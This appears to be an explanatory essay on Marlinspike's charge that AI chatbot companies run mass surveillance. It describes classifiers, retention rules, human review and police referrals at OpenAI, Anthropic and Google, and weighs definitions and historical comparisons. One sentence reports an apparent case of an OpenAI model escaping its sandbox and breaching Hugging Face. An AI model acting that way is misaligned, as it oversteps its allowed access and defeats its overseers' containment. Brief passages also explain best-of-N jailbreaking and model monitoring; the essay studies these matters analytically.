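# Moxie Marlinspike's claim that AI safety is building mass surveillance

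## What Marlinspike said, and who he is

Moxie Marlinspike is a cryptographer and entrepreneur who created Signal, a messaging app whose operator cannot read its users' messages. In an interview published in November 2026, he discussed how the companies behind AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude check their users' activity for signs of wrongdoing. "You're building a machinery of mass surveillance," he said, one "larger and more efficient than any other mass surveillance machinery in history." Mass surveillance is the systematic monitoring of a whole population instead of people already under suspicion. Marlinspike wants the companies to watch their AI models instead of their users.

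The remark comes from *Moxie Marlinspike on Cryptography, Privacy, and Mass Surveillance* (2026), an episode of economist Tyler Cowen's podcast, Conversations with Tyler. Cowen interviewed Marlinspike in front of an audience at the Progress Conference on 10 October 2026 and published the episode on 25 November. Constantin (2026) reported the remark a day later in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*, for the technology news site The Next Web. Surveillance was one of many topics in the interview, along with solo sailing, cryptocurrency and whether AI will break encryption (Marlinspike answered "I don't know"). Constantin reports no figures to support the comparison with the rest of history. The remark is a strong opinion, given in conversation by someone who knows the subject, and it still needs checking.

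### His words and the headline's

The sentence about machinery is a direct quotation from Marlinspike. He also objects to companies scoring everything users do for "badness" and sending the worst of it to human reviewers, but "badness" is the only word Constantin quotes from that description, and the rest is paraphrase. The link between the surveillance and the policing of misuse is also Constantin's paraphrase. The phrase "AI safety" appears in the headline but not in any of the remarks on surveillance that Constantin quotes, and it may well be an editor's wording.

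If so, the gloss is too broad, because AI safety work deals with two different problems. Misuse is a person using an AI system to do harm, such as planning an attack or writing malicious software. Misalignment is an AI model itself acting against the intentions of its developer or user. Cowen brought up an apparent case of misalignment, in which an OpenAI model broke out of its sandbox (a closed environment meant to contain it) and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A common defence against misuse is user monitoring, which checks people's conversations with an AI service for signs of danger. Misalignment calls for model monitoring, which checks whether the model itself behaves badly, whoever is using it.

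Marlinspike objects to monitoring users and wants to monitor models instead. As Constantin relates the idea, a lab would check its general-purpose models with a set of narrow ones, each looking for a single type of behaviour. Cowen asked whether AI watching AI really counts, and Marlinspike said it does. Many AI safety researchers would recognise this as their own line of work. The headline makes him sound like an opponent of the field, but he wants to change what it monitors.

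### From Signal to WhatsApp

Marlinspike built Signal, co-founded the nonprofit associated with it and was the first chief executive of its company. The app uses end-to-end encryption, which means the sender's phone scrambles a message and only the recipient's phone can unscramble it, so the server that relays the message cannot read it. His wider influence has come through the Signal Protocol, the set of rules the app uses for this encryption, which much larger companies have adopted. Conversations with Tyler lists WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger and Skype among the services that rely on it.

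In April 2016 Marlinspike, writing as moxie0 (2016), announced in *WhatsApp's Signal Protocol integration is now complete* that every message and call between up-to-date copies of WhatsApp now had end-to-end encryption, and that over a billion people a month were using the protocol. Users did not have to switch anything on. Two details of the design suggest how he thinks. Once a copy of WhatsApp had recognised a contact as fully capable of encryption, it would no longer send that contact unencrypted messages, even if the contact went back to an older version, so a malicious server could not make the app drop its protection. Two users could also verify that their session was authentic by comparing a sixty-digit code, either scanning it or reading it aloud. Neither safeguard requires the user to trust WhatsApp. That July, moxie0 (2016) described Facebook Messenger's new encrypted feature, Secret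 Conversations, in *Facebook Messenger deploys Signal Protocol for end-to-end encryption*.

Marlinspike (2015) was already calling surveillance "arguably at an all time high" in the abstract of a conference talk, *Making private communication simple*. Readers may want to discount his 2026 superlative a little for that reason, though surveillance can keep reaching new highs. He also has some personal history with surveillance. The Cowen interview touches on an unexplained flag that, for a time, came up in secret whenever he flew abroad. He no longer runs Signal. Its president is Meredith Whittaker, according to the Signal Technology Foundation, and nothing suggests that Marlinspike was speaking for Signal.

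### What a chatbot company can see

Signal's approach does not carry over easily to chatbots. A chatbot app normally encrypts the user's question in transit, so a stranger on the same wireless network cannot read it. The company's server then decrypts the question, because the model has to compute on the actual words to answer. In a Signal conversation the two users are the ends and the company is in between, whereas a chatbot company's server is itself one of the ends. Ordinary end-to-end encryption would therefore still let the company read the conversation, though it would keep everyone else out.

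Once the text is on the server in readable form, the company can do more with it than produce an answer. It can keep a copy, use that copy to train later models, and run a classifier over the text. A classifier is a program, often a small AI model, that scores a text for one property, such as whether it is about weapons. For example, a weapons classifier might score a question about nerve agents near 1 and a question about sourdough near 0. The company chooses a threshold score. Above it, the chatbot might refuse to answer, or the conversation might go to human review, where an employee or contractor reads it.

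Marlinspike's "badness" is a score of this kind, and he presumably calls the machinery efficient because of the classifier. A classifier can go through a million conversations and leave people only the handful with the highest scores, while a police force would need a great many listeners to cover a million phone calls.

### "Confessions to a Data Lake"

Marlinspike had been making a version of this argument for most of a year before he met Cowen. In December 2025 he published a post called "Confessions to a Data Lake" on the blog of Confer, his own AI chat service. A data lake is a large store of raw data that a company keeps for later analysis. His complaint in his posts from that period starts with product design. Gizmodo's *Signal's Founder Turns His Attention to AI's Privacy Problem* reports his view that an interface should reflect what the software does underneath. Signal looks like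 a private conversation between two people, and it is one. A chatbot also looks like a private conversation, or a private journal, but the company behind it can access the text and sometimes trains on it.

He thinks the mismatch does more harm with chatbots than with earlier technology, because a chatbot "actively invites confession". Search queries reveal what people want to know, but talking a problem through with a chatbot also reveals how they reason and what they are unsure about. Marlinspike expects advertisers to eventually exploit this information to sell things or steer behaviour.

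Marlinspike told Cowen that the user seems to be talking to an assistant who is getting to know them as a friend, "but actually, it's a huge group chat with many, many more people". The comparison is fair as a description of who could read a conversation, but less accurate about who does. Members of a group chat routinely read the messages, whereas by Marlinspike's own account the companies send only the worst-scoring conversations to people.

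His emphasis has shifted since the Confer posts. In Gizmodo's account of them, the threats are commercial ones, such as targeted advertising, data brokers and future training runs, and don't include the policing of misuse. By October 2026 that policing had become his main charge, although he also told Cowen that chats end up in a data lake for training and analysis. The two complaints fit together less well than they seem to, because if companies would store everyone's conversations for business reasons anyway, a decision to stop looking for misuse wouldn't reduce how much they store.

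### His stake in the matter

Marlinspike's own service, Confer, sells the privacy he says AI lacks. According to Dataconomy's *Signal co-founder launches privacy-focused AI service Confer* (2026), free users get 20 messages a day and five active chats, while $35 a month buys unlimited use and more advanced models. That is well above the price of ChatGPT Plus, and Confer presents the difference as the cost of real privacy. The service encrypts each prompt and sends it to a sealed part of a server that Marlinspike says even he cannot look into.

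He has a second interest through Meta, the owner of WhatsApp. In March 2026 he announced that he would work to build Confer's privacy technology into Meta's AI products while Confer remained independent, and he compared the plan to the WhatsApp project of ten years before. The security engineer Alec Muffett quoted the announcement in *Moxie Marlinspike, of Signal fame, announces partnership with Meta* and predicted that it would "cause a safety regulatory meltdown". Muffett did not elaborate, but presumably he meant that regulators who expect a company to catch dangerous conversations will object if it has made itself unable to see them. The AI companies do not appear to have replied publicly to Marlinspike's interview with Cowen.

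Marlinspike was saying much the same about messaging a decade before he had an AI product to sell, so it is hard to believe that he adopted the position for the sake of Confer. His commercial interest is a better reason to check his factual claims against other people's accounts than to doubt his sincerity. He told Cowen that Claude and ChatGPT "are not operating private services", and others agree on the substance. The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp* describes every major AI chatbot before that launch, including Meta's own assistant, as able to read its users' conversations.

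### The argument in five premises

Marlinspike's case in the interview can be split into five claims, though he did not lay them out step by step there. Each claim could be true or false regardless of the others.

1. **AI companies score everything their users do, and people read the worst of it.** The word that needs testing is "everything". A company might exempt some customers, or check only some kinds of use.
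2. **This is mass surveillance, on a scale without precedent.** There are two claims here, one about what kind of thing the monitoring is and one about its size. Someone could accept that the monitoring covers a whole population and still doubt that it outdoes what intelligence agencies or advertising networks have built.
3. **The effort to prevent misuse is what drives it.** The rival explanation is that companies hold readable conversations mainly for other purposes, and that safety checks make use of data which would be there regardless.
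4. **Companies could watch the models instead.** This has to mean that model monitoring would prevent enough of the harm that user monitoring now prevents.
5. **A private service is feasible, for the largest companies too.** Marlinspike told Cowen that the big labs could build one.

The evidence for his feasibility claim has grown since he first made it. In May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, a mode that lets WhatsApp users talk to Meta AI without Meta being able to read the conversation. Cross-Border Data Forum's *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* calls it "the most significant structural move in consumer chatbot privacy" in two years.

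The claim about watching models looks like the weakest of the five, because misuse is different from misalignment. If a person gets a chatbot to write malware by asking for it in harmless-looking parts, the model has done what it was asked at every step and may have no bad tendency for a monitor to find. The person has the harmful intention, and any evidence of it is in what they typed. Also, if the narrow models did their checking during live conversations as well as in tests before release, they would have to process users' text just as a misuse classifier does.

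Marlinspike could give up that claim and still reach his conclusion by another argument. Signal's operator cannot see what criminals write to each other, and he accepted that drawback long ago. In an older interview, Popular Science's *Moxie Marlinspike Makes Encryption for Everyone*, he argued that it does little harm. He pointed out that strong encryption software had been around since the 1990s, but most people ignored it because it took three extra clicks per email. Serious criminals will always make those clicks, he argued, so mass surveillance catches only the ordinary people who don't bother. He similarly told Cowen that law enforcement should stay deliberately imperfect.

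For chatbots, the argument depends on what a determined person can get elsewhere. Encryption is a set of published algorithms, and a criminal's copy works as well as anyone's. The nearest equivalent in AI is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how it is used. If such models are nearly as capable as the monitored services, monitoring mostly burdens the innocent, as Marlinspike says it did with email. If they are much weaker at the dangerous tasks, a would-be attacker has a reason to risk using a monitored service, and the company has some chance of noticing.

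## How AI companies monitor their users

According to Constantin, Marlinspike's first premise is that AI companies score everything users do for "badness" and send the worst of it to human reviewers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all published rules detailed enough to check most of this. But these are the companies' own accounts, and companies tend to claim permission for more than they do in privacy notices and to stress their vigilance in safety statements. The rules are therefore good evidence of what can happen to a conversation, but much weaker evidence of how often it happens.

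An AI company can block a reply, record a flag against the conversation or account, or tell somebody outside the company. Blocking need not involve a person or leave a record. A flag keeps the text in storage for longer and may lead to a human reading it. Someone might accept blocking and still object strongly to the other two. Marlinspike objects mostly to the recording and reading.

### One conversation, step by step

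OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, gives the fullest current account of how the company monitors ChatGPT users. Automated systems analyse what users write and how they behave. The tools include classifiers, AI models that reason about a text before judging it, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. OpenAI says that some risks only become clear from a pattern within a long conversation, or across several, so its systems have to consider earlier messages too. For example, a question about how to find out where a manager lives might look innocent by itself, but less so if the user has spent the evening complaining that the manager sacked him and then asks about setting fire to a house.

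OpenAI first tries to keep its model from helping with violence. It trains the model to refuse such requests, and if the model answers anyway, a classifier can block the answer. In the post *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), the company said it automatically blocked responses that its classifiers identified as going against the model's safety training. It admitted that some got through, usually because the classifier had underestimated how severe the content was.

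Anthropic can also have a weaker model answer a query instead of refusing it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* describes how this worked when Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026. Anthropic could block a query about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and route it to an older model, Opus 4.8, which the company said happened in under 5% of sessions. Neither refusing nor rerouting a query requires the company to keep any data, because software can score and block a message without storing it.

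When OpenAI's systems flag an account or a conversation, trained staff review the message that triggered the flag, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. In the example, the reviewer would probably read the whole evening's complaints. According to OpenAI, the reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules, or escalate the case for closer investigation.

If the breach is serious enough, OpenAI disables the account, may ban the user's other accounts, and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. The user can appeal. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a milder additional step, which would let ChatGPT end a chat when someone keeps fixating on hurting another person (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Most enforcement involves only OpenAI and the user.

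In a small share of cases, OpenAI tells someone outside the company, who may be a parent rather than the police. It may notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if its systems and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. The parents do not get access to the conversations, only the information OpenAI thinks they need to keep the teenager safe.

### When OpenAI goes to the police

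OpenAI's August 2025 post set out a fairly narrow rule for referring users to the police. A small team reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to harm others, and if they found an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company said it "may refer it to law enforcement". It said it was not referring cases of self-harm, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private.

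Within months, OpenAI loosened its criteria for reporting users to the police. Ann O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, explained the change in a February letter to Canada's AI minister after the killings in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement had helped OpenAI revise the criteria to allow for people who plan violence but never discuss the target, means and timing with a chatbot. O'Leary wrote that under the new protocol OpenAI would have told the police about the perpetrator's account, which it had banned but not reported in June 2025.

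Under the rule now in force, published in its April 2026 statement, OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The wording is firmer than before ("notify" instead of "may refer"), but a change of verb in a company blog post may not mean much. The flexible criteria matter more, because reviewers can now decide that a threat is credible without having seen a plan, which leaves more to their judgement.

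OpenAI made more than 200 referrals under this policy between July and September 2026. As Rijo points out, the company did not say which countries were involved, how many referrals led to arrests, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. It linked to news reports of two cases. In one, OpenAI passed information about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The police accused him of talking to ChatGPT for two months about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking officers. They held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI handed over only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

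Police also get information by asking for it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations or files in the first half of 2026, 620 requests for other data, and 28 emergency requests. In the previous six months, OpenAI received 75 content requests and disclosed data in response to 62 of them. The authorities normally make such requests because they already have a suspect, whereas a referral starts with the company's own monitoring. OpenAI made over 200 referrals in one quarter, so it now seems to volunteer information about violence more often than governments request users' content.

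Reports of child sexual abuse material far outnumber both. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI made 126,597 of them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US clearing house that passes them to the police. That is roughly 300 for every violence referral, if the rate held through the summer. OpenAI may submit several reports about the same user or image, so the figure is not a count of offenders. US law requires providers to report this material when they become aware of it, but not to search for it. The great majority of OpenAI's reports to outsiders therefore fall under a legal duty that other AI companies share, and have little to do with the policies on violence that attract most of the attention.

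### What each company keeps, and for how long

Retention is how long a company keeps a conversation in a form it can read. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) give the periods for consumer accounts. OpenAI's safety statements give none, but as of 2025 OpenAI told ChatGPT users on its help pages that it would remove a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days, with some exceptions.

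| | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Claude (Anthropic) | Gemini (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What software checks | What users write and how they behave | Chats and coding sessions | Chats, using safety classifiers and filters |
| Who may read it | Trained staff, after a flag | Approved reviewers, after a flag (a rule published for some business customers) | Google's reviewers and contractors, for quality as well as safety |
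| Ordinary conversations | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days (as of 2025) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | 18 months by default; 72 hours if the user turns saving off |
| Flagged or reviewed conversations | No fixed period in its safety statements | Text for up to 2 years, scores for up to 7 | Up to 3 years after human review |
| When it goes to the police unprompted | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | No threshold in its retention rules | No threshold in its stated legal grounds |

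Anthropic's retention rule comes close to what Marlinspike calls "badness," though the word sounds like a caricature. When an automated system flags a chat as breaking the rules, Anthropic may keep the text for two years and the "trust and safety classification scores" for seven. The scores can therefore remain for five years after the text is deleted, when nobody can reread the chat to check whether the classifier was wrong. The rule as written does not require a person to confirm the flag first.

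Google keeps a chat longer once a person has reviewed it, and after that, the user cannot remove Google's copy by deleting their own. Reviewers read suspicious chats, but also ordinary ones to improve the product. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to contractors, which gives some protection, but not to people who mention their name or employer in the text.

Google's users can stop reviewers from reading their future chats for product improvement by turning off the Keep Activity setting or using a temporary chat. Neither choice stops the safety checks. Google says it still uses these chats to protect itself, its users and the public, "including with help from human reviewers".

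Google is less clear about when it would give user data to the police. It processes Gemini data to comply with enforceable government requests and to protect people against harm "as required or permitted by law". The second purpose is broad enough to cover reporting a user without being asked, but users can't tell from it what would trigger a report.

### Patterns across many conversations

Some misuse can't be detected from any single message. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets past the safeguards. A classifier that keeps no record of each message after scoring it could not link the attempts. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also be spread across many requests. The need to detect these patterns is the main safety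 argument for storing conversations as well as scoring them.

Anthropic also analyses conversations in bulk with a system called Clio, which is listed as a topic in its *Data Handling & Retention* help pages. The company explained the method in a December 2024 research paper. A Claude model summarises each conversation and is instructed to leave out identifying details. Software then groups summaries with similar meanings, and a model writes a title and description for each group and arranges the groups into a hierarchy. An analyst might see that many people are asking for help with debugging web pages, and roughly how many, without opening any of their chats. Clio discards groups that are too small, because a description of what three people are doing can be almost as revealing as a description of one. A model also checks the finished descriptions for private information.

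Anthropic tested the privacy protections by having a model grade the material for private details at successive stages. It found that private details became much rarer through the stages and had almost vanished from the final groups. But a language model did both the redacting and the grading, so both steps could miss a detail that such models don't recognise as identifying. The tests also measure what analysts see, while Anthropic's software still has to process the original conversations.

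Clio is mainly a research tool, and calling it surveillance of individuals would be an exaggeration when analysts use it to count topics. But Anthropic has also used it to look for coordinated abuse, such as groups of accounts generating spam. To ban anyone in such a group, the company has to identify the accounts behind the pattern.

### Customers who are watched less

Businesses often use AI models through an API, which connects their own software to the model. By default, OpenAI generates abuse-monitoring logs for all API use and keeps them for up to 30 days. These logs may contain prompts, replies and classifier outputs. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* lists the same 30-day period for ordinary API traffic, and the same two- and seven-year periods for flagged chats that apply to consumers.

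Some customers can negotiate zero data retention, under which the company does not store their prompts or the model's replies after processing a request. The scoring continues under this arrangement. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that automated systems still check each interaction separately, and that OpenAI keeps any image flagged as possible child abuse for a person to examine. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw the arrangement from a particular customer for particular models, for instance to investigate a severe risk.

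In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its most capable models, overriding existing agreements. Its *Covered Models* policy requires it to keep prompts and replies for at least 30 days when customers use a model powerful enough to need extra safeguards. The policy covers Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, both released in November. By default, no Anthropic staff can read the stored conversations of affected business customers. Only a small set of approved reviewers can gain access, for example after an automated flag, and Anthropic says it records each time they do in a log they cannot alter.

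Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, still found the rule difficult, and by September Anthropic had designed an alternative with more than a hundred of them, including large banks. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the new system, which lets customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software scans a moving window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and sends any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee needs to read any of the data. Anthropic planned a phased rollout from the autumn, and in the meantime it let eligible customers use the Fable models with zero retention after all. Its real-time classifiers still apply to all their traffic.

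In August, OpenAI previewed a similar system called Private Safety Processing. It also looks for patterns across interactions, but OpenAI itself receives a signal giving the category and severity of a problem, without the text. OpenAI can use that signal to decide whether to act against the customer.

These arrangements matter for Marlinspike's argument because both companies evidently think they can score a bank's traffic for dangerous patterns without their own staff reading it. The bank's employees are still monitored, since their employer gets the alerts, but the AI company sees much less. The companies designed these systems for organisations with lawyers, regulators and large budgets. Ordinary ChatGPT and Claude subscribers have no equivalent choice.

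The US military receives the least monitoring. During its legal dispute with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, Anthropic said it had no access to the prompts that the department sends to Claude. Contractors run the model on classified cloud systems, where Anthropic cannot read the traffic or shut the model down. The company was defending itself against the suggestion that it might sabotage or spy on a customer, so it had a strong reason to stress how little it could see. If its description is accurate, Anthropic cannot monitor the department for misuse, and only the government or its contractors could.

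### Vetted access

A company can also check the customer before the conversation starts. Anthropic releases its strongest model as Fable, which has extra safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and as Mythos, which is less restricted. Anyone can use Fable, but an organisation has to ask Anthropic for access to Mythos 5.2 and become an approved partner. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the previous version, Mythos 5.1, as limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

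A security team and a criminal might use the same words to ask for help finding a flaw in a piece of software, so no classifier could reliably tell them apart from the text. Knowing that the request comes from a hospital's security department helps a great deal. But the customer gives up its anonymity, and an independent researcher without an institution may find it hard to qualify.

Anthropic monitors even the partners it has vetted. Its 30-day retention rule and automated review apply to Mythos 5.2, the more capable model that approved partners get, just as they do to Fable 5.2.

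### How much of the premise holds

The claim that companies score everything is nearly true of OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic applies real-time classifiers to all commercial traffic on its strongest models, even when it stores nothing, and OpenAI checks individual interactions even under zero retention. The clearest exceptions are the classified military deployments. OpenAI also lists a few API functions, such as audio transcription, for which it keeps no abuse-monitoring data. The evidence is thinner for Google, which describes safety classifiers and flagged interactions but does not say that it scores every chat.

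Marlinspike's claim that the worst conversations go to human reviewers is true for ordinary ChatGPT users, and Google's reviewers also read chats to deal with breaches of its rules. Anthropic permits human review after a conversation is flagged but doesn't promise to review every flagged conversation. The claim is false for business customers whose contracts bar the AI company's staff from reading their conversations. It understates Google's monitoring, because people at Google also read chats that nobody has flagged.

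None of this shows how many conversations human reviewers read. OpenAI's roughly 200 referrals came at the end of a process that starts with automated checks on hundreds of millions of users. The company has not said how many conversations its systems flagged or its staff opened before making those referrals.

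## Whether the monitoring is mass surveillance, and how large it is

Marlinspike's second premise is that this monitoring amounts to mass surveillance, and that none in history has been larger or more efficient. Many scholars define "surveillance" neutrally, though the word sounds like an accusation. The sociologist David Lyon (2022), in *Surveillance*, defines it as "focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details" meant to influence, manage, protect or direct people. This definition covers both a health service tracking an outbreak and the East German secret police. Lyon adds that people who say "monitoring" tend to care about whether it works, while people who say "surveillance" tend to care about power. The AI companies largely fit the first description, and Marlinspike the second.

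Mass surveillance, unlike targeted surveillance, begins without prior suspicion, according to a UN special rapporteur's report quoted in Common Dreams' *UN Report Finds Mass Surveillance Violates International Treaties and Privacy Rights* (2014), though he was writing about states. Size alone is a poor test because it also covers censuses. Underwood and Saiedian's *Mass surveillance* (2021) defines the term as observation scaled up past some threshold, and its first example is a Babylonian census in 3800 BC.

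Roger Clarke's definition in *Mass Surveillance* (2011), a briefing for the Australian Privacy Foundation, is more useful because it includes a purpose. He describes an organisation systematically monitoring large numbers of people, mainly to find those who belong to some class of interest. Finding them creates suspicion, which then justifies watching them more closely. OpenAI does something close to this when its software checks everyone's messages and its staff then read the conversations around flagged ones.

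### Spam filters, banks and confidants

A spam filter scans every email its users receive, but hardly anybody calls it surveillance. A definition in Frej Klem Thomsen's *The concepts of surveillance and sousveillance* (2019) helps to explain why. Under this definition, an agent, which can be a piece of software, surveils a person by observing them extensively enough, with the intention of getting information about them, and by a method suited to getting it. But nobody runs a spam filter to find out about the recipient. The filter puts a message in a folder and usually does nothing else with it.

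A chatbot classifier that blocks a dangerous answer and keeps no record is much like a spam filter. The comparison no longer holds once the company attaches the classifier's score to an account, because the company then has information about a person.

Banks' checks on their customers are a better match. An American bank monitors all its customers' transactions for unusual ones and sends suspicious activity reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. In the *Complex Systems* podcast episode *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, host Patrick McKenzie says FinCEN receives about 4 million reports a year and that nobody reads 99.99% of them. The banks' monitoring is mass surveillance by Clarke's definition, and the law requires it, but many people accept it. Someone could likewise call AI companies' monitoring mass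 surveillance and still think it is justified.

It is harder to classify the monitoring of a service that people choose to use. Thomsen excludes information that the target communicates to the observer, because we would normally call that an interview. He also quotes the philosopher Kevin Macnish's definition, which limits surveillance to monitoring people "without their consent". ChatGPT users accept OpenAI's terms and type their messages into its product, so under either condition the company's monitoring might not count as surveillance.

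But if a hospital ran every consultation through software that scored patients for criminality, the patients would be under surveillance even though they chose the hospital and spoke freely to their doctors, because they were talking to their doctors and not to the people behind the software. Similarly, chatbot users write to the assistant to get an answer, and few mean to address a safety team.

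Consent does not settle whether the monitoring is surveillance either. It seems to bear more on whether surveillance is fair than on whether it is happening. Thomsen himself notes that public CCTV is still surveillance when the operator advertises it. In *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2014), the UN human rights office (OHCHR) doubted that consumers really know what data they are sharing, with whom, and for what use. Conversations with Tyler summarises Marlinspike as tentatively preferring consent-based surveillance to the centralised kind. An AI company could reply that users already consent through its terms of service, but that reply is weaker for an employee whose firm has told them to use the chatbot.

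### Whether scanning counts before anyone looks

Judge Richard Posner argued in a 2005 newspaper article, quoted by the privacy blog TeachPrivacy, that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy". He reasoned that a computer is not sentient and that its sifting keeps people from reading most private data. Manhattan Institute's *Computers Can't Eavesdrop* makes the same case for the phone-tracking programme of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. On this view, "eavesdropping" might become the right word once a person looks at the results, which happens in only a tiny fraction of cases.

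There is something to this. Most people would probably rather have software scan their medical questions than have a stranger read them.

By contrast, the security technologist Bruce Schneier argues in *Surveillance by Algorithm* (Schneier on Security, 2014) that computer scanning can be surveillance even if no person looks at the data. The fact that people could look, he says, "is what makes it surveillance". He disputes a 1982 Defense Department manual under which the department has "collected" information only when an employee receives it for use. By that logic, he says, a friend with thousands of books at home has collected only the ones he has read. He also rejects a Google executive's old defence of scanning Gmail for advertising, which compared it to being seen naked by your dog. A dog can't remember the details or tell anyone, whereas a computer can store what it scans and alert a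 person.

Schneier concedes that nobody would need to worry about a computer as isolated as the dog, so his disagreement with Posner is narrower than it looks. A classifier that blocks an answer and keeps no record of it is fairly close to the dog, but Posner's argument is much weaker for one that selects conversations for people to read.

Better software also weakens the case for treating machine monitoring as harmless. The ACLU, the American civil liberties group, points out that an eavesdropper's intelligence matters because it affects the quality of the information that gets flagged or kept. A keyword search might miss a veiled threat that a language model would detect. Open Rights Group's *Automate and chill* adds that data protection law does not distinguish between access by machines and humans, because it assumes that a human is ultimately in charge of both.

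In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights took a middle position, treating bulk interception as a gradual process in which the interference with privacy grows. The British government had argued that the only meaningful interference came when it selected communications for examination. UK Human Rights Blog's *UK’s Bulk interception of communications violated Articles 8 and 10* (2021) lists the four stages: intercepting and initially keeping the communications, applying search terms to them, having analysts examine the results, and keeping or sharing the final product. A chatbot company's storage, classifiers, human review and police referrals correspond quite closely to these stages. OHCHR goes further than the court and counts collection and retention as an interference even if nobody consults the data.

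The European Court of Human Rights did not hold that bulk interception is always unlawful, but it said that a body independent of the executive should authorise the interception, that the authorisation should at least identify the types of search terms, and that an independent authority should supervise every stage. It also said that anyone who suspects interception should have an effective remedy. The ruling concerns states, so it does not directly bind OpenAI or Anthropic. But it is a reasonable standard for judging them, and they would do poorly by it because they choose their own categories of danger and a banned ChatGPT user appeals to OpenAI itself.

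Under Clarke's definition, "mass surveillance" is a fair description of scoring everyone and linking the scores to accounts, but not of blocking alone. The term doesn't imply that a company is behaving like a police state.

### Whether it is the largest in history

"Larger" could refer to how many people the watchers cover, how much they capture, how much of it people read, or what the watchers can do to someone.

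| | People covered | What the watchers capture | How much people read | Power over those watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stasi, 1989 | 16 million | Informants' reports, letters, phone calls | Probably most reports | Prison, lost jobs, travel bans |
| NSA programmes disclosed in 2013 | Potentially most internet users | Bulk call records, and content from much internet traffic | A tiny fraction, by the NSA's account | Intelligence for arrests and military strikes |
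| China's monitoring of online speech | More than 1.1 billion internet users | Posts and messages on domestic platforms | No reliable figure | Deleted posts, closed accounts, detention |
| ChatGPT | About 900 million a week in early 2026 | Whole conversations, including the replies | No published figure | Closed accounts, reports to the police |

ChatGPT covers far more people than the Stasi, the East German secret police, did. OpenAI's last detailed study of usage, written with academic economists, found 700 million weekly users sending about 2.5 billion messages a day in July 2025, and both numbers have surely grown. The Stasi covered a country of 16 million people, though it watched them extremely closely. Underwood and Saiedian report a German government estimate of up to 500,000 informants, and a former colonel's figure of 2 million including occasional ones. Archivists working from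 the Stasi's own files put the number at around 189,000, which is still more than one East German in a hundred.

It is harder to argue that AI monitoring is larger than surveillance by the NSA and its British partner, GCHQ. The Open University's *Government Mass Surveillance* quotes the campaign group Liberty, which said in 2016 that it understood the British agencies to be handling 50 billion communications a day, twenty times the ChatGPT figure. Michelle Cayford's *SURVEILLE Paper on Mass Surveillance by the National Security Agency* (2014) reports that the US phone company Verizon had to give the NSA records of its customers' domestic calls every day. Two senators said this had gone on for seven years. The records showed who called whom and for how long, but not what anyone said.

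China has about as many people as ChatGPT has users, and the state enforces its monitoring system. Chinese law requires internet companies to police what their users post and check users' real identities. Researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found in 2020 that the messaging app WeChat analysed files sent between accounts registered outside China and used the results to censor accounts registered inside it. A Chinese user can go to jail for a post that offends the government. OpenAI can't arrest anyone, although its reports to the police may lead to an arrest.

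Many of these figures are not comparable. Liberty's "communications" may include small technical events that people wouldn't normally call messages, and a phone record contains far less text than an evening's conversation with a chatbot. Phone records are not necessarily less revealing, however. OHCHR warned that such metadata, taken together, can reveal more about someone's life than the content of their messages.

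Even experts have misread the leaked numbers. Cayford describes reports that the NSA had collected 70 million phone calls in France in a month, 60 million in Spain and 46 million in Italy. It later emerged that those countries' own intelligence agencies had gathered the data and shared it with the NSA, and that some of it came from war zones such as Afghanistan.

The NSA's own figures, by contrast, make its monitoring look misleadingly small. In 2013 it said it "touched" only 1.6% of internet traffic and selected 0.025% of that for review. But Techdirt's *Did The NSA Think The Public Can't Do Math?* cites an estimate that communications made up 2.9% of American traffic, so a small share of the total could include a large share of what people write to each other. The AI companies have released no comparable percentage for human review, though Constantin mentions an earlier Next Web report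 that contractors read real ChatGPT conversations.

Marlinspike's claim that this is the largest surveillance machinery in history looks unproven at best. Gmail alone is bigger if every kind of automatic scanning counts, since Google said in 2023 that it blocked nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day. The AI companies' monitoring wouldn't count at all if surveillance has to be backed by a state's power. A narrower claim is more plausible, because the chatbot companies may well run the largest system in which software judges the meaning of private thoughts that people have written out at length.

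### What it costs to read a billion messages

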